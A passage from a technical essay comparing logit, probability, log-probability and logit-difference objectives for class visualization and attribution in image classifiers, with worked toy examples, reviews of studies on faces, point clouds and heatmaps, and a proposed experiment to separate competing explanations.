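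With sigmoids, the logits 2, 4 and 1 become probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.73, which add up to much more than 1. Lowering the leading rival's logit from 4 to 0 reduces its probability to 0.5 and leaves the target at 0.88. The gradient of the target's log-probability is (1 − p_c) ∇z_c, so it points the same way as the logit's gradient. All three objectives now rank images in the same order, because the target's probability rises only when its logit does.

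*SIDE* (2025), a method for classifiers that explain their decisions with learned prototypes, replaces the softmax with sigmoids partly for this reason. It presents independent class probabilities as easier to interpret because each has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other classes.

Rivals can still affect what a sigmoid classifier learns. Photographs of the other classes serve as negative examples during training, so the network may learn to lower the target's logit when a rival's features are present. Removing those features would then raise the logit. When there are only two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, because a softmax over two logits gives the first class a probability equal to the sigmoid of z_1 − z_2. As Wang and Wang show, the single logit of a two-class sigmoid classifier therefore plays the same role as a logit difference in a softmax classifier.

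Sigmoids also saturate. The gradient of the probability is p_c(1 − p_c) ∇z_c, which is tiny when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Sigmoid classifiers are therefore a useful test case. If maximizing their probabilities gave poor images while maximizing their logits gave good ones, competition in the softmax could not explain the difference.

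## Do probability objectives fail because of rival classes or because of weak gradients?

The gradient of a class's probability p differs from the gradient of its logit in direction, because of the rival classes, and in length, because of the factor p(1 − p). Either difference could ruin a class visualization. Simonyan and colleagues blamed the rival classes. But p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1, so weak gradients could also hinder the optimizer at the start, at the end, or both.

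### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the suppression explanation, the optimizer raises the probability mostly by lowering the rivals' logits, so the finished image contains features that lower the scores of other classes and little of the target. If this is right, the log-probability should fail too, because its gradient has the same direction as the probability's, and a larger step size should not help. During the run, the rivals' logits should fall while the target's barely rises.

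According to the weak-start explanation, maximizing the probability fails in the first steps. The probabilities of 1,000 classes always average 0.001, and if a few classes take most of the total for a grey or noisy image, most of the others start far below that. The probability's gradient is then so small that the image hardly changes. If this explanation is right, maximizing the log-probability should work well, and maximizing the raw probability should do worst for the classes that start lowest.

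Early satisfaction means that the classifier becomes nearly certain before the image has much in it, so the probability and the log-probability saturate. If this is the cause, both objectives should produce poor images that the classifier still gives a probability close to 1. The target's logit should rise, but much less than when the optimizer maximizes it directly.

A simple calculation shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the rivals' logits never change, so that there is no suppression at all, and suppose each step along the logit's gradient raises the target's logit by 0.1. With the same step size, a step on the log-probability raises the logit by 0.1 × (1 − p), and a step on the probability raises it by 0.1 × p(1 − p). The climb then takes roughly this many steps:

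| Objective | From p = 0.001 to 0.5 | From p = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 69 | 46 |
| Log-probability | 79 | 1,020 |
| Probability | 10,100 | 1,080 |

Maximizing the log-probability instead of the probability removes the slow start but leaves the slow finish almost unchanged. The slow finish affects the picture as well as the running time. Maximizing the log-probability takes about 1,100 steps to bring the target's probability to 0.99, and those steps raise the target's logit by 11.5. Maximizing the logit directly raises it by about 110 in the same number of steps, which is nearly ten times as much added evidence if we read logits as evidence.

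### The case against the rival classes

The weak-start explanation comes from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, where Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the optimization is ill-conditioned, which roughly means that no single step size suits all of it. In the calculation above, a step size 1,000 times larger would fix the slow start, but by the time the probability reached 0.5, each step would be 250 times as large as a step on the logit, and the image would probably overshoot.

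Their argument is careful but has little direct evidence behind it. They report that the log-probability worked well, but they never compare it with the raw probability. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues repeats the argument and the report that the log-probability worked well, but adds no comparison.

One of their experiments does give some evidence about the rival classes, though. They reproduced one of their earlier methods, which had maximized logits through an image generator, but maximized the log-probability instead. They got the same kind of images with the same lack of variety. If the rival terms were very harmful, the new images should have looked worse. However, the generator can draw little except realistic images, so it could have hidden the harm.

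Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found less support for a similar idea, that a softmax is harder to optimize through. They knew of this problem from research on adversarial examples, where the remedy is to work with the log-sum-exp of the logits. *Feature Visualization* describes this as equivalent to optimizing the softmax but generally easier. The log-sum-exp alone doesn't single out a target class, so they presumably mean the log-probability, which is the target logit minus the log-sum-exp. When they tried this remedy, it did not seem better than maximizing the raw probability.

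This seems at first to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. If maximizing the probability fails because of weak gradients at the start, maximizing the log-probability should have worked clearly better.

### What the optimizer hides

The two results may be compatible, because the optimizer affects how much a gradient's length matters. The Distill article's images came from Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts its own step sizes. For every number it controls, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, and then multiplies by the chosen step size. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, the numerator and the denominator shrink equally and the step stays the same. (A small constant in the denominator, usually 0.00000001, breaks this rule only when the gradients are extremely small.)

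Judging from the formulas, an optimizer that normalizes its steps should largely remove the difference between maximizing the probability and maximizing the log-probability, because their gradients point in the same direction. Neither group measured this. The Distill result is what one would expect with Adam, the article's default optimizer, though the article doesn't state which optimizer it used to compare objectives. The result is little evidence about plain gradient ascent, which Simonyan and colleagues used.

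Weak gradients at the start of optimization are a poor explanation for the Distill group's preference for logits, because Adam should already have corrected for them. The remaining explanations are suppression of rival classes and early satisfaction of the objective.

Adam helps much less with early satisfaction. With the usual settings, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so after the gradient collapses, the average still reflects the large gradients from the climb. If the gradient suddenly became 1,000 times smaller, Adam's denominator would need almost 14,000 steps to shrink by the same factor, and the Distill images took only 2,560 steps. A log-probability run with Adam should therefore slow down sharply once the classifier is nearly certain, while a logit run continues at full speed.

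The argument has an exception when the optimizer subtracts a penalty from the score. Adam rescales the combined gradient of the score and the penalty, so it cannot change the balance between them. With a norm penalty, the image stops changing when the penalty's gradient, which moves it towards grey, cancels the score's gradient. At a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the raw probability is a thousandth of the gradient of the log-probability. With the same λ, the image therefore stops after moving about a thousandth as far, as long as the probability stays that low. The penalty could have kept the 2013 images faint in this way, as well as through the probability's upper limit of 1, and neither Adam nor more optimization steps would have fixed it.

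The Distill group controlled noise mainly with random transformations and a Fourier parameterization, neither of which involves a penalty. This difference between the two objectives should therefore also have been small in their setting.

### Certain before the details appear

Research on adversarial images has recorded the softmax saturation that causes probability objectives to be satisfied early. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) follows images whose optimization continued after the classifier had reached full confidence. The logits kept rising at each step, but the softmax output stayed the same. The cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient left at that point.

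This shows that the gradient fades, but not that the image is still poor when it does. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for the second point in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation*. They worked with diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Classifier guidance steers this process toward a chosen class by adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that class at each step. The classifier is trained on noisy images so that it can classify unfinished ones.

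Li and colleagues generated 5,000 images and noted when the length of the classifier's gradient fell below 0.15. In almost every case, this happened before the textures and other fine details of the class had formed, because the classifier could already recognize the class from a rough outline or the colours. The diffusion model then finished the image without the classifier's guidance.

Their remedy changes the gradient's length but not its direction. It multiplies the guidance by the ratio of the largest possible entropy of the classifier's prediction to the actual entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so it drops towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.999 and the other 999 ImageNet classes share the rest equally. The largest possible entropy is 6.91 and the actual entropy is 0.015, so the guidance becomes about 470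 times stronger. This offsets much of the thousandfold shrinkage in the log-probability's gradient.

The remedy, combined with a change to the classifier's training, improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on ImageNet from 12 to 6.78 for a diffusion model trained without class labels. FID compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. For a model trained with labels, FID improved only from 4.59 to 4.09.

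The rescaling leaves the rival terms in place, so these results suggest that a fading gradient can cause problems even without suppression of rival classes. But the reported gains combine the rescaling with a retrained classifier, whose gradients may also point in different directions. Li and colleagues also wanted realistic images rather than a faithful picture of what a classifier has learned, and they did not test logits.

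### Comparisons on faces

The closest thing to a recent comparison on images comes from privacy research. Researchers test how much a face recognizer reveals about the people in its training data by generating a face that the recognizer assigns to one of them. Each person is a class, so this amounts to class visualization with a generative model as the image prior. A second recognizer, trained to recognize the same people, then scores whether the image shows the right person. Most class visualizations have no such score.

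Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the log-probability with the logit in three existing methods. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who wrote the 2019 survey.) The second recognizer accepted more of the faces with all three. In tests on the recognizer IR152, for example, the share of faces accepted rose from 80.5% to 92.5% for one method and from 30.6% to 78.5% for an older one. For the third method, tested on a ResNet-34, it rose from 60.0% to 68.3%.

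Their explanation is that the log-probability can rise by suppressing the other classes. It improves when the image's features match the target person's last-layer weights better, but also when they match everyone else's less well. Only the better match to the target's weights brings the face closer to that person's photographs.

The experiment cannot confirm this, because switching from a log-probability to a logit both leaves out the rival classes and avoids saturation. The logit version also added a penalty that kept the features close to a reference point estimated from public photographs. Without it, the optimizer could have raised the logit just by making all the features larger. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) found the same penalty useful with a different objective, so the penalty may account for part of the improvement.

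An experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. They blamed the vanishing gradient and replaced the log-probability with the target's logit minus the highest rival logit. This difference still includes a rival class but never saturates.

If suppressing rival classes were the main problem, this change should not have helped, because the new objective rewards lowering the top rival's logit as much as raising the target's, even after the classifier is certain. Yet Yuan and colleagues report a significant improvement in accuracy for a VGG16 recognizer. The improvement was largest when the generator was trained on faces less like the photographs of the target people. They optimized with Adam, so the result is also consistent with the inference that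 Adam does not fix the weakening of gradients as the classifier becomes confident.

However, the same objective also helped train the generator, so some of the improvement may have come from a better generator rather than from the final optimization. As with all these studies, a generator that can produce only faces may hide the harm that suppressing rival classes would do to an image optimized without that constraint.

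Later work on faces has not settled the question. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, gives both the vanishing gradient and the rival term as reasons to drop cross-entropy. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* reports that the logit difference performs best among the proposed replacements, including the logit with its penalty, and extends it from the single highest rival to several of the highest. If including rivals in the objective were the main fault, adding more of them would be unlikely to improve it. But these methods also differ in their generators, so a ranking of their results is weak evidence about the objectives.

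### A three-way comparison on point clouds

In *DAM* (Diffusion Activation Maximization), Tan (2024) directly compared the logit, the probability and the log-probability, but for three-dimensional shapes instead of images. Tan visualized the classes of PointNet, a classifier for point clouds, which represent each object as a set of points on its surface, here 1,024. PointNet had learned the 40 classes of ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects such as airplanes, chairs and vases, and classified 89.2% of the test objects correctly.

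The method uses classifier guidance. A diffusion model turns random points into a shape over 250 steps, and at each step the gradient of the chosen objective pushes the points towards the target class. Early on, when the points are still mostly noise, much of this gradient comes from a second copy of PointNet trained on noisy shapes. Tan generated ten shapes per class and evaluated them in several ways:

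| Objective | Success rate | Modified Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 |

The success rate is the share of shapes that PointNet assigned to the intended class. FID here compares PointNet's features for the generated shapes with its features for real ones. Tan concluded that the log-probability is clearly best, agreeing with Nguyen and colleagues. Of the two airplanes shown for each objective, those made by maximizing the logit had more stray points, and those made by maximizing the probability were malformed.

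None of the three explanations predicts this pattern. Suppression predicts that maximizing the logit should give the best shapes, but the logit has by far the worst FID. A weak start should keep the raw probability from reaching the target class, but the raw probability succeeded more often than either alternative. Early satisfaction also predicts an advantage for logits.

The log-probability's advantage is also less clear than it looks. The classifier being explained failed to recognize the target class in more than a third of the shapes this objective produced. Its lead depends heavily on the modified Inception Score, which Tan uses to measure how representative and diverse the shapes are. The score is the exponential of the average difference between PointNet's predictions for pairs of shapes, so identical predictions give the minimum of 1.

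Tan does not specify which shapes form the pairs, but they probably come from the same class. If they came from different classes, successful shapes should get very different predictions and the score should be far above 1.049. Within a class, ten vases that PointNet confidently recognizes score close to 1, while a mixture of recognized and unrecognized vases scores higher. The log-probability's high score may therefore partly reflect shapes that PointNet failed to recognize.

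The results also depend heavily on the guidance scale, which multiplies the classifier's gradient. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that increasing this scale raised the classifier's probability for the intended class to nearly 100%. Larger scales can also make the images more faithful to the class but less varied. A fair comparison therefore needs a separately tuned scale for each objective. Tan gives one value, 0.0001, and does not mention retuning it.

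If all three objectives did use that value, the log-probability should have pushed shapes towards the target class at least as hard as the probability did, because its gradient for any given shape points the same way and is never smaller. Yet its success rate was 38 percentage points lower. Perhaps the scales differed after all, or a strong push in the first noisy steps sent the shapes in the wrong direction. Either way, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

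The diffusion model also received the class label, so it could produce a plausible airplane with little guidance from the classifier. Weak guidance would then give realistic shapes with a mediocre success rate, much like the results for the log-probability. Shapes generated with the label but without guidance would have shown how much each objective contributed.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

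The evidence so far favours early satisfaction over suppression as the reason logits do better on images, mainly because of the result with the logit difference. Weak gradients at the start, made worse by a penalty, remain a good candidate explanation for the 2013 failure. But most of this evidence comes from generators, and recent work has not provided the missing evidence for images optimized without one. Zhu and Cangelosi, for instance, chose logits in 2025 because of the argument about rival classes and did not try the alternatives.

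The formulas suggest a cleaner test, which is to vary the direction of the gradient and its length separately. The direction can be that of the logit or that of the weighted contrast, which subtracts the rivals' average gradient. The factor in front can be 1, 1 − p or p(1 − p). This gives six ways to update an image, four of which correspond to familiar objectives or nearly so:

| Direction | Factor | Equivalent objective | If suppression is to blame | If a weak start is to blame | If early satisfaction is to blame |
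|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | Logit | good | good | good |
| Logit | 1 − p | none | good | good | poor |
| Logit | p(1 − p) | none | good | poor | poor |
| Weighted contrast | 1 | Log-odds | poor | good | good |
| Weighted contrast | 1 − p | Log-probability | poor | good | poor |
| Weighted contrast | p(1 − p) | Probability | poor | poor | poor |

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is the most informative objective to compare. It equals z_c − R, the target's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the rivals' logits, and it always ranks images in the same order as the probability. Unlike the probability's gradient, its gradient doesn't fade when p is near 0 or 1. If maximizing the log-odds gives images as good as those from logits, the rival classes are not the problem. Yuan and colleagues came close to running this test by using the highest rival logit, which differs from R by at most 6.9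 when there are 999 rivals.

The optimizer should be plain gradient ascent, since Adam would undo much of the difference between the factors. Random jitter or a hard constraint on the image would be better than a subtracted penalty, because the choice of λ then couldn't favor any objective. Each method still needs its own step size, tuned on classes that are not in the final comparison. People who don't know which method made which image could then rate the results, and a second classifier could classify them.

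One natural way to measure suppression is to record the logits at every step and divide the fall in R by the total widening of the gap. In the earlier three-class example, when both logits fell, R dropped by 3 while the gap widened by 2. Suppression therefore accounted for 150% of the widening, because the target's own logit fell by 1, which narrowed the gap.

However, a high share of suppression would not prove that suppression makes images worse. To check this, one could compare the final image from a log-probability run with the image from a logit run, begun from the same starting image, at the step where it reached the same target logit. If the two images look equally poor, the log-probability run stopped with too little evidence for the class. If the logit run's image is clearly better, suppressing the rivals has damaged the other image in a way that isn't reflected in the target logit.

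## Does maximizing a logit show what sets the class apart?

If an optimizer does suppress rival classes, this harms the image only for some purposes. Lowering the scores of other animals is a distraction for someone who wants to know what raises a classifier's score for "hartebeest", an African antelope. But if they want to know how the classifier tells a hartebeest from an impala, another antelope, an image that raises both scores equally doesn't help. This is the main argument against logits in Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey.

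### The hartebeest and the impala

Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the hartebeest logit is likely to produce an image that also has a high impala logit, because the two animals look alike. The impala logit could even end up higher, since the objective doesn't include it, and the classifier would then label the image an impala. The researchers recommend selective stimuli, images that excite the target class more than any other, and suggest maximizing the probability or log-probability to get them. Neuroscientists also prefer selective stimuli when they study what a brain cell responds to.

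The example comes from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method of maximizing logits through an image generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They found many pairs of CaffeNet classes whose generated images a person could hardly tell apart, such as hartebeest and impala, or baboon and macaque. To check whether their method was at fault, they compared four such pairs with the training photographs that scored highest for each class. The paired classes looked just as similar in the photographs. A few differences were visible in both the photographs and the generated images: the impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than the hartebeest, and the bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than the tree frogs. They could see almost no difference between Indian and African elephants in either set of images.

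So logit images can contain the features that distinguish a class, but they also contain features it shares with other classes, and a viewer cannot tell which are which. The 2016 paper also mentions a trial with softmax probabilities, which gave "distinctive patterns" for the two elephants. It doesn't show these images and leaves their interpretation to future work.

A clear logit image is also poor evidence that the classifier can recognize the class reliably. When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues visualized the 15 classes on which CaffeNet was least accurate, the images looked as good as those for the 15 best classes. They attributed the low accuracy to confusion between very similar classes, such as "tiger cat" and "tiger". The same caution applies to Zhu and Cangelosi's logit images of a ladybug, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple, three classes that are easy to tell apart. Comparing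 the monarch with ImageNet's other butterflies would be a harder test.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, measured something close to the hartebeest problem, using pieces of photographs instead of generated images. For each class, they took up to 60 photographs that the classifier assigned to it and used the class's logit to find the activity inside the network that supported the class. They reduced this activity to six recurring patterns, found the photo crop that best matched each pattern, and joined the six crops into one image. When they did this for "Alaskan malamute", a sled dog, the classifier gave the joined image a probability of 0.14 for malamute and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog". They concluded that they had explained "a more generic dog". They then looked for patterns that separate malamutes from Siberian huskies, and the malamute's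 probability rose to 0.50.

Comparing the two classes may not fully explain the gain, because the second set of patterns came from a small linear classifier instead of logit-based scores. The choice of layer also matters. In a ResNet-50, the joined image failed to get the intended label for 437 of the 1,000 classes with patterns from an earlier layer, but for only 59 with patterns from the last convolutional layer.

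### A shark, a ray and a deer

A made-up classifier with three classes and four features makes it easier to see what each objective rewards. Its logits are

- shark: 3 × water + 2 × fin
- ray: 3 × water + 2 × disc
- deer: 2 × antlers

where "disc" is the flat, round body of a ray. In a blank image all four features are zero, so each class has a probability of 1/3. The table shows how fast three objectives rise, starting from the blank image, as each feature increases.

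| Feature | Shark logit | Shark log-probability | Shark logit minus ray logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fin | 2 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Disc | 0 | −2/3 | −2 |
| Antlers | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |

For water, the average that the log-probability's gradient subtracts is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2, which leaves 1.

Maximizing the shark logit produces an image with more water than fin, because water raises that logit faster. The image correctly shows what counts as evidence for a shark. But water raises the ray logit just as fast, so it cancels out in the difference between the two logits and doesn't help distinguish sharks from rays.

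The log-probability is a compromise in which water keeps some weight because it helps to separate the shark from the deer. That weight is always three times the deer's probability, so it vanishes as the deer's probability approaches zero. If the shark and the ray are then equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability has the same direction as that of the logit difference but half the length. The weight of water never becomes negative, so any water that the optimizer drew early on will stay unless an image prior removes it. Images made by maximizing the log-probability can therefore contain features that the target shares with other classes, although Nguyen and colleagues state that selective images contain only features exclusive to the target.

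Suppression is therefore a defect if the question is what counts as evidence for a shark, because it takes weight away from water and penalizes discs and antlers, which do not affect the shark logit. If the question is what distinguishes a shark from a ray, suppression is useful because it removes the water. But someone checking whether the classifier relies on water could look at a shark-minus-ray image, see no water and wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

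In this example, a rival class can overtake the target if it gives a shared feature enough weight. Suppose an image prior limits the total strength of the features, so that their squares add up to 1. The highest possible shark logit then comes from 0.83 of water and 0.55 of fin. This image has a shark logit of 3.6 and a ray logit of 2.5, so the classifier still labels it a shark. But if the ray's weight for water were 5 instead of 3, the same image would have a ray logit of 4.2, and the classifier would label it a ray.

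Trained networks have features that raise a rival class's logit more than the target's. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped which groups of features in GoogLeNet raise which logits. Features for windows, cranes and water raised the "fireboat" logit, but the window features on their own raised the "streetcar" logit even more. Telling the two classes apart requires looking at the background, which is water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars.

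### Elephants before and after the softmax

The same choice between scores arises in attribution, where researchers have compared the results on trained networks. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) replaced one small patch of a photograph at a time, usually 10 by 10 pixels, with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. They recorded how each replacement changed the output for a class. In their heatmaps, red marks evidence for the class and blue marks evidence against it.

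They made one set of heatmaps from the logits and another from the softmax outputs, using the change in the class's log-odds for the second set. In one photograph, AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit heatmaps looked very similar, because the same features identify every kind of elephant. The softmax heatmaps differed, and the ears were decisive. This is plausible, since African elephants have much larger ears than Indian ones. The results for dog breeds were similar.

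These are a few hand-picked photographs, but Wang and Wang's blurring tests on birds give quantitative support for the same conclusion. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated that work, they chose photographs at random from those with a strong second class. The logit heatmaps for the top two classes differed mostly in intensity. The contrastive heatmaps were nearly complementary, with areas in favour of one class counting against the other. Wang and Wang found logit heatmaps better for locating the object and probability heatmaps better for showing the contrast between classes.

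In these heatmaps, "evidence against" a class can simply be evidence for another class. In a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face counted for "cockatoo" but parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the body supported the classifier's second-ranked class, "white wolf". The body could even have raised the cockatoo logit, as long as it raised the wolf logit more.

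Single-class explanations can coincide even when the classes look different. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes a photograph containing a zebra and an African elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard attribution method, marked both animals whichever class it was explaining. A contrastive version marked only the zebra for "zebra". But according to the paper, contrastive explanations always separate the classes but are "not necessarily semantically meaningful for every class". Subtracting one explanation from another nearly always leaves a remainder, which may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

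### Choosing the rival openly

The rivals that matter most to a log-probability can change from step to step, so a viewer of the finished image usually doesn't know which classes it contrasts with the target. A logit difference avoids this by naming the rival in advance. To study how a network distinguishes impalas from hartebeests, Nguyen and colleagues propose maximizing the impala logit while minimizing the hartebeest logit. The simplest such objective is

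z_impala − z_hartebeest

They show no images made this way.

The choice of rival can greatly change the image. In the made-up classifier, the shark logit minus the *deer* logit gives water its full weight of 3 again. Two images of this classifier's shark class could therefore both be correct even if one showed plenty of water and the other showed none. A logit difference also ignores every class other than the two being compared. Antlers have no effect on shark minus ray, so the classifier could still classify an image with a high difference as a deer. Checking the probabilities of the finished image would reveal this.

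In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) used logit differences to explain how a ResNet-50 classified photographs. They described each class by ten concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's last hidden layer. They split each concept's effect on the difference into its effects on the target class's logit and the rival class's logit.

The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several important concepts raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled in the difference between the two, as the effect of water does. One of the beagle's own concepts favoured the foxhound over the beagle. When the beagle was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, less of the evidence cancelled and more of the concepts favoured the beagle.

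Visser and colleagues tested their ranking of concepts on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the logit difference more than removing two random ones. Their ranking outperformed an ordinary single-class ranking most clearly for concepts that favoured the rival class. But for beagle and foxhound, altering the top two concepts also changed the score for dogs in general relative to everything else. Trained networks evidently don't fully separate the features that classes share from those that distinguish them.

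Another option is to combine all the rivals into one. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tried subtracting the mean of the rivals' logits, the highest of them, or a version of their log-sum-exp from the class's logit before computing Grad-CAM heatmaps. On ImageNet, subtracting the mean gave heatmaps that closely matched the ordinary logit's, much as Wang and Wang had found with birds. If the shark and 50 of its 999 rivals give water a weight of 3 and the other rivals give it none, subtracting the mean lowers the weight of water only from 3 to 2.85. Piland and colleagues see the match as an advantage, because they want a replacement for Grad-CAM that is harder to manipulate. But it is a drawback for finding out what separates a shark from a ray, because water keeps most of its weight.

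### Features that are missing from the image

Selective images may not show everything that makes them selective. In the shark-minus-ray objective, a disc has a weight of −2, so it lowers the score. But a blank starting image has no disc to remove, and if the network's features cannot go below zero, as is common, the optimizer can only leave the disc out. The finished image shows just a fin. Maximizing the shark logit also produces an image without a disc, although the disc's weight there is zero. A viewer cannot tell from the images alone whether a disc counts heavily against a shark or makes no difference.

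The problem could be worse with the log-probability, which depends on the logits of 999 other classes in an ImageNet classifier. The optimizer can lower those logits by erasing patterns that happened to support the other classes, which leaves nothing to see. It can also add patterns that lower them, and these would be visible but need not resemble any part of the target. The "distinctive patterns" in the unpublished elephant images might have been added for this reason.

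This is less of a problem for heatmaps of photographs, because a photograph can contain the rival's features, and the heatmap can mark them as evidence against the target. For generated images, a simple remedy is to make the reverse image too. Maximizing ray minus shark would bring out the disc. An image for hartebeest minus impala might have short horns or none, and few viewers would guess from it that horns mattered. If long horns count towards "impala", the reverse image should show them.

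## What does one logit mean when only differences between logits affect predictions?

In the made-up classifier of sharks, rays and deer, water has a weight of 3 in the shark logit, so an image that maximizes this logit contains a lot of water. But another classifier can make the same predictions with a water weight of 0 in its shark logit. The predictions therefore don't fully determine what a logit visualization shows.

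### The same predictions from different logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, chicken and dog were 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Adding 10 turns them into 11.0, 12.2 and 10.3. This multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(10), which cancels in the division. The chicken probability is still 0.69, although the chicken logit is more than five times as large.

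The added number can also vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g of the image x to every logit:

new z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g, and g can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

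The shark classifier shows what this does to a class visualization. All three versions in the table give every image the same probabilities:

| Class | Original logit | After subtracting 3 × water | After adding 5 × antlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 3 × water + 2 × fin | 2 × fin | 3 × water + 2 × fin + 5 × antlers |
| Ray | 3 × water + 2 × disc | 2 × disc | 3 × water + 2 × disc + 5 × antlers |
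| Deer | 2 × antlers | 2 × antlers − 3 × water | 7 × antlers |

Suppose again that an image prior makes the squares of the features add up to 1. The image with the highest shark logit then has water and a fin in the original version, only a fin in the second, and 0.81 of antlers, 0.49 of water and 0.32 of fin in the third. All three versions classify this last image as a shark, with a probability of 0.47, even though it consists mostly of antlers, which count towards "deer".

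A more extreme g could make the visualizations of every class look the same. If g were a large negative number times the squared distance between the image and a photograph of a teapot, maximizing any class's logit would produce the teapot. Maximizing a probability, a log-probability or a logit difference would not, because g cancels in all three.

Shift invariance also complicates the original complaint about suppression. In the earlier example, the leading rival's logit fell as the logits changed from 2, 4 and 1 to 2, 0 and 1. Suppose we add to every logit a function g that is 0 for the starting image and 4 for the finished one. The logits now go from 2, 4 and 1 to 6, 4 and 5, but each image's probabilities are unchanged. The leading rival's logit no longer falls, and the target's rises by 4. Predictions alone therefore don't determine whether an optimizer suppressed the rivals or added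 evidence for the target. That question has an answer only if something fixes the common shift.

Probabilities are not completely safe from manipulation either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a small, rapidly repeating ripple to the loss hardly changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. This trick is weaker than the other one because it slightly alters the predictions. It could trap an optimizer that follows the log-probability's gradient, but couldn't turn a poor image into a high-scoring one, because the ripple's height limits how much any score can change.

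### A false heatmap from an unchanged classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such an alteration to VGG19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Its last pooling layer divides the image into a coarse grid and has many features for each position. They summed the features in the upper left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit.

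The altered network gives every image the same probabilities as the original. Lerma and Lucas then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball in a photograph. The heatmap from the original network's logit marked the ball, but the one from the altered network's logit marked the upper left corner. For the class "maze" in the same photograph, the heatmap from the altered network's logit marked the corner again, while the other heatmaps marked the lines on the grass. A photograph of a dog gave the same result. In every case, the heatmaps from probabilities were the same for both networks.

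The demonstration consists of a few examples, but the algebra guarantees that the probability heatmaps stay the same for any image. It also implies that a class visualization made from the altered network's logits would be misleading. Strong features in the upper left corner raise every logit, so images for different classes would probably all have a conspicuous pattern there. (Other researchers have altered networks specifically to fool feature visualization, by different means.)

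Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a network that recognizes horses by a watermark that happens to appear on the horse photographs. A heatmap that marks the watermark is correct, since the watermark affects the prediction. The added connection does not affect the prediction, so marking the corner is an error of the method.

Further training would not remove the connection, because training changes a weight only if doing so changes the loss, and adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the loss. In their paper on scores before and after the softmax, Lerma and Lucas suggest that a similar shift might arise by accident for the same reason. They note that two training runs could in principle produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. They regard the probabilities as the network's intended output, because the training data specify a target for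 each probability but not for any individual logit.

### Logits as densities

Srinivas and Fleuret offer an account of what a logit measures, if not how the classifier decides. Any set of logits defines a joint probability density over images and classes:

p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total over all possible images and classes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every image. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes gives the probability of a class given an image. Z cancels, leaving the softmax formula. So a classifier's predictions are always consistent with this density, although it wasn't trained to model images.

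Taking logarithms gives

z_c(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c) + log Z

The last two terms do not depend on the image, so maximizing the logit finds a mode, or peak, of the implicit density p(x | c). On this reading, Simonyan and colleagues' images show the most probable picture of each class under the network's implicit density, apart from the effect of the norm penalty. The random jitter in later methods resembles the noise added to gradient ascent to draw varied samples from a density instead of finding its peaks.

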